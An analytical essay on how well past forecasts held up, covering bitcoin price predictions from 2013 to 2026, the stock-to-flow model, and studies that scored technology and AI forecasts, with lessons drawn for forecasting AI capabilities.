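In early January 2014, with bitcoin at $775, the news site CoinDesk polled its readers on whether the price would reach $10,000 that year. *56% of Bitcoiners Believe the Bitcoin Price Will Reach $10k in 2014* (2014) reports that 56% of the 5,500 respondents expected it to, 31% did not, and 13% chose an answer that ridiculed the idea. The price had started 2013 at about $13, so a further thirteenfold rise seemed modest to many respondents.

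Mark T. Williams, a former Federal Reserve bank examiner who taught at Boston University, made his prediction on 17 December 2013, when a bitcoin cost $684. He said it would trade for less than $10 by the first half of 2014. According to Invezz (2013), he argued that bitcoin had no tangible value, that more nimble competitors would improve on it, and that governments would restrict it. He expected the price to plummet once people saw that bitcoin would not become the world's currency.

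Both forecasts failed. At the end of June 2014 the price was about $640, or 64 times Williams's figure. It ended the year at $319.70, according to IBTimes UK, so the optimists' figure was 31 times too high. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Predictions for 2014* (2014) judged that Williams was arguably closer than most of the bulls. In dollars he was, since he missed by about $630 and they missed by $9,680. But ratios are a better measure for a price that had just risen almost sixtyfold in a year, and by that measure he did worse. If he had chosen the end of December as his date, the two errors would have been almost equal, because

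√(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316

and the price that day was within about 1% of this.

Williams did not concede. In CoinDesk's *Mark T. Williams to Bitcoin Bulls* (2014), published a month before his deadline, he said that "asset bubbles cannot be easily timed" and that he still expected much lower prices at some point. He also cited a February crash that had briefly taken the price to $102 on one exchange. Without a deadline, his forecast could not be proved wrong. His original forecast did include a date, and Technology Liberation Front's *Mark T. Williams predicted Bitcoin’s price would be under $10 by now* (2014) praised him as the only critic willing to give one.

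The optimists were right that bitcoin would reach $10,000 but wrong about when. SiliconANGLE's *Bitcoin teases $10,000* (2017) describes it passing that price on South Korean and Japanese exchanges on 27 and 28 November 2017, almost three years after their deadline. The American investor Tim Draper got both the price and the date right. In 2014, when the price was about $424, he predicted that it would reach $10,000 by the end of 2017, according to Meyer's *Bitcoin Is Very Close to Crossing This Major Milestone* (2017). The date mattered to anyone who acted on these forecasts. Someone who bought at $1,000 in November 2013 had lost two-thirds of the money 13 months later and had to wait another three years for the tenfold gain.

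By early 2015 most of the enthusiasm had gone. Bitcoin was at $279 when CoinDesk again asked its readers to predict the year-end price. *62% of People Say Bitcoin Will End 2015 Below $500* (2015) reported that only 43 of about 2,700 respondents expected more than $11,000, and that the most popular answers were between $300 and $500. The price ended 2015 at about $430. These forecasts were much better than the earlier ones, but that may only be because the respondents started from a lower price.

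### Forecasts from 2017 to 2026

The table lists some of the best-known later forecasts. Most of the figures for 2026 come from *Bitcoin Prognose nach dem Crash* (2026), a German survey of price targets.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Novogratz, fund manager, November 2017 | "Easily" $40,000 at the end of 2018 | About $3,700 |
| John McAfee, software entrepreneur, November 2017 | $1 million by the end of 2020 | About $29,000 |
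| Kenneth Rogoff, economist, March 2018 | $100 much more likely than $100,000 in ten years | Passed $100,000 in December 2024 |
| Tim Draper, April 2018 | $250,000 by 2022 | About $16,500 at the end of 2022 |
| Tim Draper, December 2022 | $250,000 by mid-2023 | About $30,500 |
| Standard Chartered and Bernstein, 2024 | $200,000 at the end of 2025 | About $87,500 |
| Mike McGlone of Bloomberg Intelligence, December 2025 | A fall to $10,000 possible in 2026 | Lowest so far about $40,800 |
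| Luke Gromen, analyst, December 2025 | A fall to about $40,000 possible in 2026 | Lowest so far about $40,800 |
| Tom Lee of Fundstrat, January 2026 | $200,000 to $250,000 at the end of 2026 | About $44,000 on 6 December |
| Bernstein, August 2026 | $125,000 at the end of 2026 | About $44,000 on 6 December |
| Citi, by October 2026 | $113,000 for 2026 | About $44,000 on 6 December |

In March 2018, Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said bitcoin was more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 in ten years. It cost about $11,000 at the time, so reaching $100,000 required a ninefold rise and reaching $100 required a fall of 99%. He thought the fall was more likely because he expected governments to regulate bitcoin severely. In August 2025 he publicly asked what he had missed. He said he had been far too optimistic about sensible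 American regulation, had underestimated demand from the underground economy, and had not foreseen that people in charge of regulation could hold large amounts of cryptocurrency themselves. His ten years run until March 2028, and the price is below $100,000 again, but it would have to fall by more than 99% to reach $100.

CoinDesk's *State of Bitcoin Q2 2014* (2014) quotes a different claim Rogoff made that year: "Not a currency; it isn't going to be a currency." That claim has held up much better, since few people set prices or draw salaries in bitcoin. He judged fairly well how bitcoin would be used but still got its price badly wrong, because people were willing to pay a great deal for something they did not spend.

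McAfee promised to eat part of his own body on television if he was wrong. In January 2020, almost a year before the deadline, he called the forecast a ruse to attract new users. Draper kept the same price target but pushed back the date by which he expected Bitcoin to reach it.

The banks lowered their price targets but kept the same target date. Standard Chartered once expected bitcoin to reach $300,000 by the end of 2026. It cut this to $150,000 in December 2025 and to $100,000 two months later, when its head of digital assets research, Geoffrey Kendrick, also warned that the price might first fall to about $50,000. The Block's *Standard Chartered halves bitcoin price targets through 2030* (2026) reports that the bank cut its target again on 4 December, to $60,000, after the price had fallen below $50,000. Kendrick's warning was therefore better than the bank's target. Reaching even $60,000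 by the end of the year would require a rise of more than a third in under four weeks. A target that is lowered as the price falls adds little information beyond the price itself.

Gromen's figure of $40,000 was within about 2% of the lowest price, but he described it as a possible scenario, which could have been valid even if the price had not fallen that far. Other figures are treated as forecasts only when people repeat them. JPMorgan's $266,000, for example, is the price at which bitcoin's total value would match that of privately held gold, after adjusting for volatility. The bank did not offer it as a forecast for 2026.

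### The stock-to-flow model

Most of these forecasters relied on judgement, but in March 2019 an anonymous investor who writes as PlanB published a formula based on scarcity. PlanB measured scarcity as the stock of existing coins divided by the flow of new ones in a year. Gold has a high ratio because miners add only a small percentage to the world's supply each year. Bitcoin's ratio rises on a schedule because its software halves the number of new coins about every four years.

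PlanB took the logarithm of bitcoin's total market value and the logarithm of the stock-to-flow ratio (SF), and fitted a straight line through about nine years of monthly figures. The result was

ln(market value) = 3.3 × ln(SF) + 14.6

and the line accounted for 95% of the variation. Each halving roughly doubles SF, which multiplies the predicted value by 2³·³, or nearly ten. For the period after the halving of May 2020, PlanB predicted a total value of about $1 trillion, or $55,000 a coin. Bitcoin reached that price in February 2021, and the model became famous.

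By then PlanB had published a revised version that predicted $288,000 for the years before the next halving. The highest price in that period was about $74,000. After the halving of April 2024 there were about 19.7 million coins, and miners were adding about 164,000 a year, so SF was 120. The original formula then gives

e^(3.3 × ln 120 + 14.6) ≈ $15.9 trillion

or about $800,000 a coin. The record, in October 2025, was about $126,000, and the price in December 2026 is about one-eighteenth of the formula's figure.

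The line fitted the past so well largely because both quantities had grown over time. Two series that both rise for years will usually be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other, which statisticians call a spurious regression. Bitcoin's software sets the supply schedule in advance, so the stock-to-flow ratio is little more than a measure of the date, and the regression could not separate the effect of scarcity from that of anything else that had grown since 2009, such as the number of people who had heard of bitcoin. PlanB had many monthly prices but only two halvings to study. The logarithms also made the fit look better than it was, because when a value has risen many thousandfold, a line can miss by a factor of three and still look close.

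The formula also leaves out demand. If it held through the halvings due in about 2028 and 2032, the total value of all bitcoin would pass $1,500 trillion, roughly three times the wealth of all the world's households. The halving schedule had been public for a decade when PlanB wrote, so if traders had believed that a halving would multiply the price by ten, they would have bought beforehand and pushed the price up early.

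### How likely was $10,000?

A humbler model does not try to say which way the price will go. It starts from how much the price usually moves and works out how likely a large move is. Suppose that bitcoin costs $1,000 at the end of November 2013 and that its annual volatility, the standard deviation of a year's change in the logarithm of the price, is 100%. Suppose also that the average expected gain is zero. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the price is what statisticians call lognormal, and the chance that it is at least ten times higher after T years is

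P = 1 − Φ((ln 10 + σ²T/2) / (σ√T))

where σ is the volatility and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The term σ²T/2 keeps the average price at $1,000. Without it, a few enormous gains would pull the average up.

Thirteen months is 1.083 years, so T is 1.083. The numerator is then 2.303 + 0.542 = 2.844 and the denominator is 1.041, which gives a ratio of 2.73. About 0.3% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the chance of a price of $10,000 or more at the end of 2014 is about 0.3%. The chance of the price reaching $10,000 at any time in the 13 months is higher, at about 0.8%, because it could reach that level and then fall back.

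This probability depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises from 0.3% to 1.2% if volatility is 150% instead of 100%, and to about 5% if volatility stays at 100% but the price is expected to triple on average. An enthusiast who believed that bitcoin was a wonderful investment could therefore have defended a probability of 5%, which is far too low to justify saying "definitely".

Real prices also have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves happen far more often than a normal distribution predicts. With 100% volatility, the same model would have given the rise of 2013 a chance of about one in 400,000. A typical daily move in the model is 5.2%, so a 22% fall in a day should happen about once in 2,700 years. Mint's *Bitcoin prices plunge below $42,000 for first time in 3 yrs* (2026) reports a fall of as much as 22% on 4 December 2026, and bitcoin lost more than a third of its value in a single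 day in March 2020.

The model assumes that volatility is constant and that each day's change is independent of the last. In practice, days with large price changes come in clusters. Many traders buy with borrowed money, and when the price falls, exchanges automatically sell these traders' holdings, which lowers it further. IBTimes Australia's *10 Reasons Bitcoin Price Is Going Down* (2026) puts these forced sales at more than $4 billion within 24 hours in the December crash. News also arrives unevenly. The 0.3% is therefore probably too low, and a few percent would have been a reasonable answer.

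Williams's forecast looks much worse. In this model, the chance of a fall from $684 to below $10 in just over six months is about one in 30 million. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because he predicted a collapse caused by regulation and competition, and the model leaves out such events. A worldwide ban or a fatal flaw in the software was unlikely in 2014, but surely more likely than one in 30 million.

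### How a price differs from a capability

A price already reflects other people's forecasts. If traders had agreed in November 2013 that bitcoin would be worth $10,000 in a year, they would have immediately bid the price up to nearly that much. Anyone who forecasts a large rise therefore has to believe that the buyers and sellers who set today's price have missed something. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do don't affect what they can do now in the same way. If mathematicians all agreed that computers would one day prove great theorems, that might attract money and talent to the problem, but somebody would still have to solve it.

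A forecaster could be right about bitcoin's progress in 2014 and still be wrong about its price. Microsoft, Dell and Expedia began to accept bitcoin that year, and venture capital investment in bitcoin companies more than tripled to $314.7 million, but the price fell by 58%. The Indian office of Lightspeed Venture Partners, an American investment firm, had predicted about $100 million of investment and a price of $4,000 to $5,000. Investment was about three times what it predicted, while its price forecast was more than twelve times too high. Buyers who paid $1,000 in late 2013 were already counting on a lot of growth, so growth alone was not enough to keep the price up.

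The crash of December 2026 also came from a change in traders' expectations, this time about whether somebody might later be able to forge bitcoin signatures. On 2 December American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed mathematical discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and urged a faster move to methods that resist quantum computers. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not mention bitcoin. Kendrick thinks that about 2 million coins in old wallets are in danger, but that their owners, mostly individuals, can move them in time. The price still fell from above $61,000 on 1 December to $40,810 on 5 December, although nobody had forged a signature. Rising interest rates and withdrawals from bitcoin funds contributed to the fall.

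Prices can also reverse. Denar's *Огромен пад на Биткоинот, пазарот обвиен во страв* (2026), an article from North Macedonia, lists falls of 83% in the year to December 2018 and almost 78% in 2022. Somebody who predicted $100,000 looked right in October 2025 and wrong in December 2026. Forecasters must therefore specify whether the price only has to reach a level or has to be there on a given day. Technological capabilities rarely reverse like this. A company can withdraw a product, but the Riemann hypothesis will remain proved, and nobody expects chess computers to lose half their strength.

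Many of the forecasters own the asset. In December 2013, when a web forum user asked about bitcoin's future, the investor Cameron Winklevoss replied that his "small bull case" was a price of $40,000, though he did not know when that would happen. Cryptonewz (2013) mentions a reader who pointed out how much Winklevoss stood to gain. Draper bought about 30,000 bitcoins at a government auction in 2014. A holder profits when others believe an optimistic forecast, even if it later fails. This is a reason to check a holder's argument more carefully, but not to assume that it is wrong. Bitcoin reached $40,000 in January 2021, and Draper's first forecast came true on time.

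### What carries over to AI

Deadlines are as useful in forecasts about capabilities as in forecasts about prices. Without a deadline, an optimist such as Winklevoss, or someone who says machines will "one day" do all of a lawyer's work, can be proved right but never wrong.

Stated ranges also help if they are wide enough. The Block's *Bitcoin could trade between $60,000 and $90,000 in 2027, CoinShares says* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the asset manager CoinShares expected the price to stay broadly within that range in 2027 until inflation was clearly falling. Three days later the price was almost a third below $60,000. In the lognormal model, even with a volatility of only 50%, a price starting at $60,000 has about a one in four chance of ending 2027 within the range. A forecaster who gives a range of dates for an AI capability should also say how likely the true date is to fall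 inside it, so that researchers can later check the calibration.

Forecasters' interests matter in AI as well. People who run AI companies raise money by describing what their systems will soon do, much as the sellers of driverless cars did. Experts whose careers rest on a rival method, or on work that a machine might take over, have reasons to doubt those claims. But it is harder to tell how these interests affect a forecast than it is when the forecaster owns 30,000 bitcoins.

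The usual advice about forecasting markets does not apply well to technological capabilities. "No change" is a strong baseline for a price because traders have already acted on any trend that is easy to see. A trend in capability can continue for years after everyone has noticed it, since betting on next year's progress does not use it up. Someone who dismisses a forecast of better AI because "nobody can predict the bitcoin price either" is therefore applying a rule about markets to a technology. Extending a capability trend can still fail, as it did in Brooks's iPod example, but the reason has to come from the technology or from the people who pay for it.

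## What happens when whole collections of forecasts are scored

People remember the forecasts that succeeded or failed most dramatically, so famous quotations and price targets are a poor sample of what forecasters say. A researcher can get a better sample by taking every forecast in a book or report and judging each one after its date has passed. Few researchers have done this for technology, and their results range from 14% to 89% correct. Much of that spread comes from how they decided what counted as correct.

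### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each one. The possible ratings were 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

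Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts about business computers, lasers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. They gave their worst ratings to forecasts about human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

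The pass mark was so strict that a single dissenting judge could make a true but unremarkable forecast fail. If seven judges rated a forecast "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Judges often dissented when the wording was vague, as in "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This wording does not give exact probabilities, but right after the list they added 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 likelier innovations more than that.

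If a forecaster gives every item the same probability p, and a share a of them come true, the average Brier score is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p²

Since 45 of the 100 forecasts came true, someone who said 90% every time would have a Brier score of 0.45, and someone who said 83% would have 0.39. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Judging the forecasts more leniently would probably not have closed the gap, because a forecaster who says 90% needs 70 of the 100 to come true to score 0.25.

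Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace, 50% or less were correct.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They extracted 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four rating each forecast. When the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the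 81 forecasts scored at least 0.5. In a summary for NATO's staff college, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined.

The researchers defined "available" generously. A technology counted if any country had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if it was rare and no army relied on it. They also left out statements too vague to judge. But they removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". This made some forecasts harder to fulfil, and it means the 76% can't be used to judge whether the forecasters were overconfident.

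The 89% figure counts forecasts that pointed to a promising direction, meaning that research had made significant advances and was still going on. A forecast of fusion power would have passed that test for decades, even though no fusion plant was selling electricity. The measure is reasonable for someone choosing what to research, as both authors did in their jobs at the US Army Research Laboratory, but it shouldn't count as accuracy.

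The results by category resemble Albright's.

| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

The top three categories, which mostly concern information, average 0.87, and the four physical ones average 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The lowest-scoring category did badly partly because it combines forecasts from several authors who disagreed. Two of them expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on the ground or in the air. Their forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way, so at least two of the nine forecasts in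 that category had to fail.

### Why computing was easier to predict

Albright attributes the accuracy of the computing forecasts to steady trends. By 1967 computers were already improving and getting cheaper, and falling costs let more people experiment with them, which kept the trend going. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, found an equally regular but far slower trend in weapons. He compared mobile weapons from the longbow to the tank by the kinetic energy they can deliver per second relative to their mass. This measure has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, while computer chip performance has doubled about every two years.

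A fast trend makes forecasts more forgiving. Suppose a forecaster underestimates by a factor of ten how much performance an application will need. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the mistake delays the application by

2 × log₂10 ≈ 6.6 years

if it depends on chips, and by

15 × log₂10 ≈ 50 years

if it depends on a weapon's energy. A forecast for 33 years ahead can survive the shorter delay but not the longer one.

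This is probably only part of the explanation, since a trend doesn't help when nobody knows how to do something. More computing power alone, for example, would not have made human hibernation possible. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious". But two panels of judges found the gap using different forecasts and different rules, so it is one of the more trustworthy results in this literature.

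### Method and time horizon

The worst figure, 14%, is the success rate for forecasts of 11 or more years ahead in a 2013 study of technology forecasts, which was conducted by Fye and colleagues and is summarised by Kott and Perconti. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded about 38% of the time. The study counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. By this rule, Hsu's ten-year estimate for Go was a success and Coulom's was a failure.

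The rule can also count a false forecast as a success. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, mentions a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005. That error of about five years is within the 8.4 years the rule allows for a forecast made 28 years ahead.

Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Mullins, one of the 2013 authors, to do a larger study of forecasts for at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy, the environment and natural resources. Her team could establish what had happened for 435 of them and used 423 in the analysis. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten. The forecasters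 had no general tendency to predict events too soon, since the events were as likely to come early as late.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may be why their findings on time horizons seem to conflict. The 2013 study compared forecasts for less than about ten years with longer ones, while Mullins's new sample contained no short forecasts. Many of the forecasts in her sample were also about population and farming, which usually change slowly.

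In both studies, forecasts based on data did better than the alternatives, and Mullins found that analysing trends beat asking experts for their opinion. This fits the results on computing, but it doesn't prove that trend analysis is the better method. People ask experts when they have no trend to analyse, so the experts may have had harder questions. Mullins also left out more than 300 forecasts because her team lacked the time or information to check them, and those may have been the hardest.

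### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions Arb could judge right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. In "The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine", Karnofsky argued that Asimov's and Clarke's records were respectable because many of their correct predictions had been far from obvious. He was answering people who think long-range forecasts always look silly in hindsight.

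The programmer Dan Luu objected that the scoring was too generous to vague predictions. Other readers disagreed about whether the result applies to modern forecasters, who run surveys and spend thousands of hours on reports. Some expected these forecasters to beat three novelists. Others suspected that forecasters who want to look respectable sacrifice accuracy, but novelists also have a reason to prefer entertaining predictions to likely ones. Nobody can settle whether "a little under half" is a good score without probabilities or a baseline.

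### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 about when machines would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. Two findings became well known. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and people tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were writing. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

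The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The paper had instead used a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

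Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. Among predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The clustering was therefore much stronger among people who had chosen to work on the problem or write about it.

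Public predictions are also a biased sample, because someone who expects no human-level AI for a century has little reason to announce it. The dataset counts an early-1970s survey of computer scientists as one prediction, although it covered far more people than all the other early entries combined. Most of the scientists surveyed were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014.

Predictions from the 1960s and 1970s that AI was 15 to 25 years away were wrong, but many of those made between 2000 and 2012 have not come due, because their target dates run from 2015 to 2037. They look far more sensible in 2026 than they did in 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala collected them. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In a five-minute version of the test in 2025, judges took an OpenAI model for the human 73%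 of the time, though Kurzweil had much longer conversations in mind. If people keep saying that AI is twenty years away, they will eventually be right, but we can't tell from their earlier failures when that will be.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs a new insight, which they thought was much harder to date. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind. They took its age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved", and Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to put wide margins on such dates was sound.

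### Why these studies teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grantmaker should rely on forecasts for ten years or more. He gave seven reasons why he could not learn this from the scoring studies, starting with loose wording. One forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess program would qualify, or a program that could only do IQ tests. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the true figure differed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

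Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline to show whether their forecasts were easy or hard either. Mullins compared the forecasts she scored with "uninformed guesses" and found them better, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she modelled the guesses.

Muehlhauser also argued that most forecasters had no reason to think anyone would check their forecasts, so they may not have tried very hard to be accurate. He added that hardly any study can show why some forecasts did better than others, and that it is unclear how much we can learn from the mistakes of 1967 about people who have since practised calibration. He thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, in which experts gave probabilities, came closest to avoiding these problems.

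None of these studies yields a trustworthy percentage for long-range forecasts in general. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the same judges applied the same rules to both groups of forecasts. The gap between forecasts about information technology and those about physical systems is therefore more informative than the difference between Albright's 45% and Kott and Perconti's 76%.

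### The missing dismissals

These collections have an even bigger flaw for anyone deciding how far to trust sceptics, because they consist almost entirely of forecasts that something *will* happen. We can use them to measure how often predicted technologies arrive, but to judge sceptics we need to know how often the technologies they dismissed arrive anyway. The collections also leave out inventions that none of the listed forecasters foresaw, an omission that Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

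One can still use the results to score an imaginary sceptic who denied every forecast in a collection.

| Collection | Forecasts right | Sceptic right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 | 45% | 55% |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | 80% | 20% |
| Military, information | 95% | 5% |
| Military, physical systems | 70% | 30% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | 14% | 86% |

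In the military rows, a forecast counts as right if it scored at least 0.5. In the last row, the sceptic denies only that the event will happen around the stated date, and some of those events came earlier or later. Doubting every forecast works badly for computing and fairly well for distant dates. But real sceptics choose what to doubt, and someone who doubted hibernation but not business computers would have done much better than the table suggests.

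Genuine dismissals are rare in these collections. Kott and Perconti's list includes two, both from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who expected neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. He was right about the guns but may have been wrong about the lasers, because in 2019 the US Air Force received a buggy-mounted laser for shooting down small drones. The study defines "available" generously, which favours forecasts that a technology will arrive over dismissals.

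Kott and Perconti also describe a 30-year study of mental health care, which began in 1981 with 18 scenarios. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 20. The total doesn't show how the five mistakes were divided between the two groups, so the forecasters may have been right about anywhere from four to all nine of the scenarios they expected not to happen.

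The most relevant comparison is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, which counts against both the idea that doubt is the safe choice and the idea that sceptics are usually wrong. But "things will stay as they are" is a broader claim than "this machine will not work", and the period studied ended before the first electronic computers.

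### Rodney Brooks's dated dismissals

Rodney Brooks has kept the best record of dismissals that anyone can score. On 1 January 2018, a few months after his essay on mistaken AI predictions, he published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he explained that he wanted to slow down what he saw as irrational expectations. In most of the forecasts, he dismisses the idea that something will happen soon by giving a year it will happen "no earlier than", so each can be scored once that year arrives.

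Brooks published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in the summer of 2026. It settles everything dated before 2030 and leaves 19 predictions open. Most of his dismissals held up. He said electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He also said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and he has yet to see a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks.

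When Brooks judged himself wrong, he had usually expected too much. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he called himself "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. For example, he had expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights. The promises he was arguing against did far worse. He had listed 20 predictions about driverless cars, mostly by executives, from 2017 or earlier. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

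Brooks also scores his own predictions, which matters most in the case of Waymo. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this" and that it came eight years early. But he does not count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and he put it in a new category that he calls "hemming and hawing".

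Brooks had written in January 2019 that a driverless car must have nobody operating it remotely, so he did not invent the condition afterwards. But Waymo's remote staff give the car instructions, such as to ignore a broken traffic light, and do not steer it. An independent referee might therefore well have marked the prediction wrong. Brooks agreed to count taxis with remote help for the forecast about 50 cities, which he expects to get right under either rule.

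Brooks can also be hard on himself. He predicted that a conversational agent with a long memory would be in use by 2025, and he scored this as too optimistic because language models lack lasting memory. Another judge might have scored it as correct, since ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025. The definition of a term can also reverse a result. Brooks says nobody will be able to buy a flying car before 2036, while Mullins's report counts a forecast of flying cars by 2010 as fulfilled because somebody had built one.

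Brooks gave no probabilities, so his calibration is unknown. Many of his forecasts also depend on the same few things, such as how quickly robots learn to handle objects, so his correct answers are not all independent. He also chose what to predict, so his list covers only subjects on which he trusted his own judgment. At the end of 2017, with bitcoin above $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but he wisely left this out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. Bitcoin has never come near $200 again.

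His choice of subjects limits what the list can show about AI. He predicted that a "next big thing" would follow deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as fulfilling that prediction, but admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. Most of his dismissals about AI concern robots that have to move around homes and handle objects, and he has been right about those so far. His list sets no date for a computer that writes software or proves theorems, so it cannot show whether he would have dismissed those abilities too.

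## How experts fared when they stated probabilities

Unlike Brooks, the experts in Philip Tetlock's studies had to give a probability for every forecast. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have also asked for probabilities in forecasts about AI, and the dates for many of those forecasts have now passed.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s, Tetlock began recruiting people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 of them, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers. A country's defence spending, for example, might rise, fall or stay roughly the same, and the expert had to divide 100% among the three.

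On average, Tetlock's experts did slightly worse than someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three possible answers a 33% probability, largely because the experts were too confident. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) mention in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that crude statistical extrapolations also beat the experts.

When the experts called an outcome impossible or nearly impossible, it happened about 15% of the time. When they called one certain, it failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. "Impossible" carried some information, since an outcome picked at random from three happens 33% of the time, but listeners who took the word literally were badly misled. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds only a small penalty for this mistake. If 15% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who said 0% each time scores 0.15, and one who said 15% scores 0.1275.

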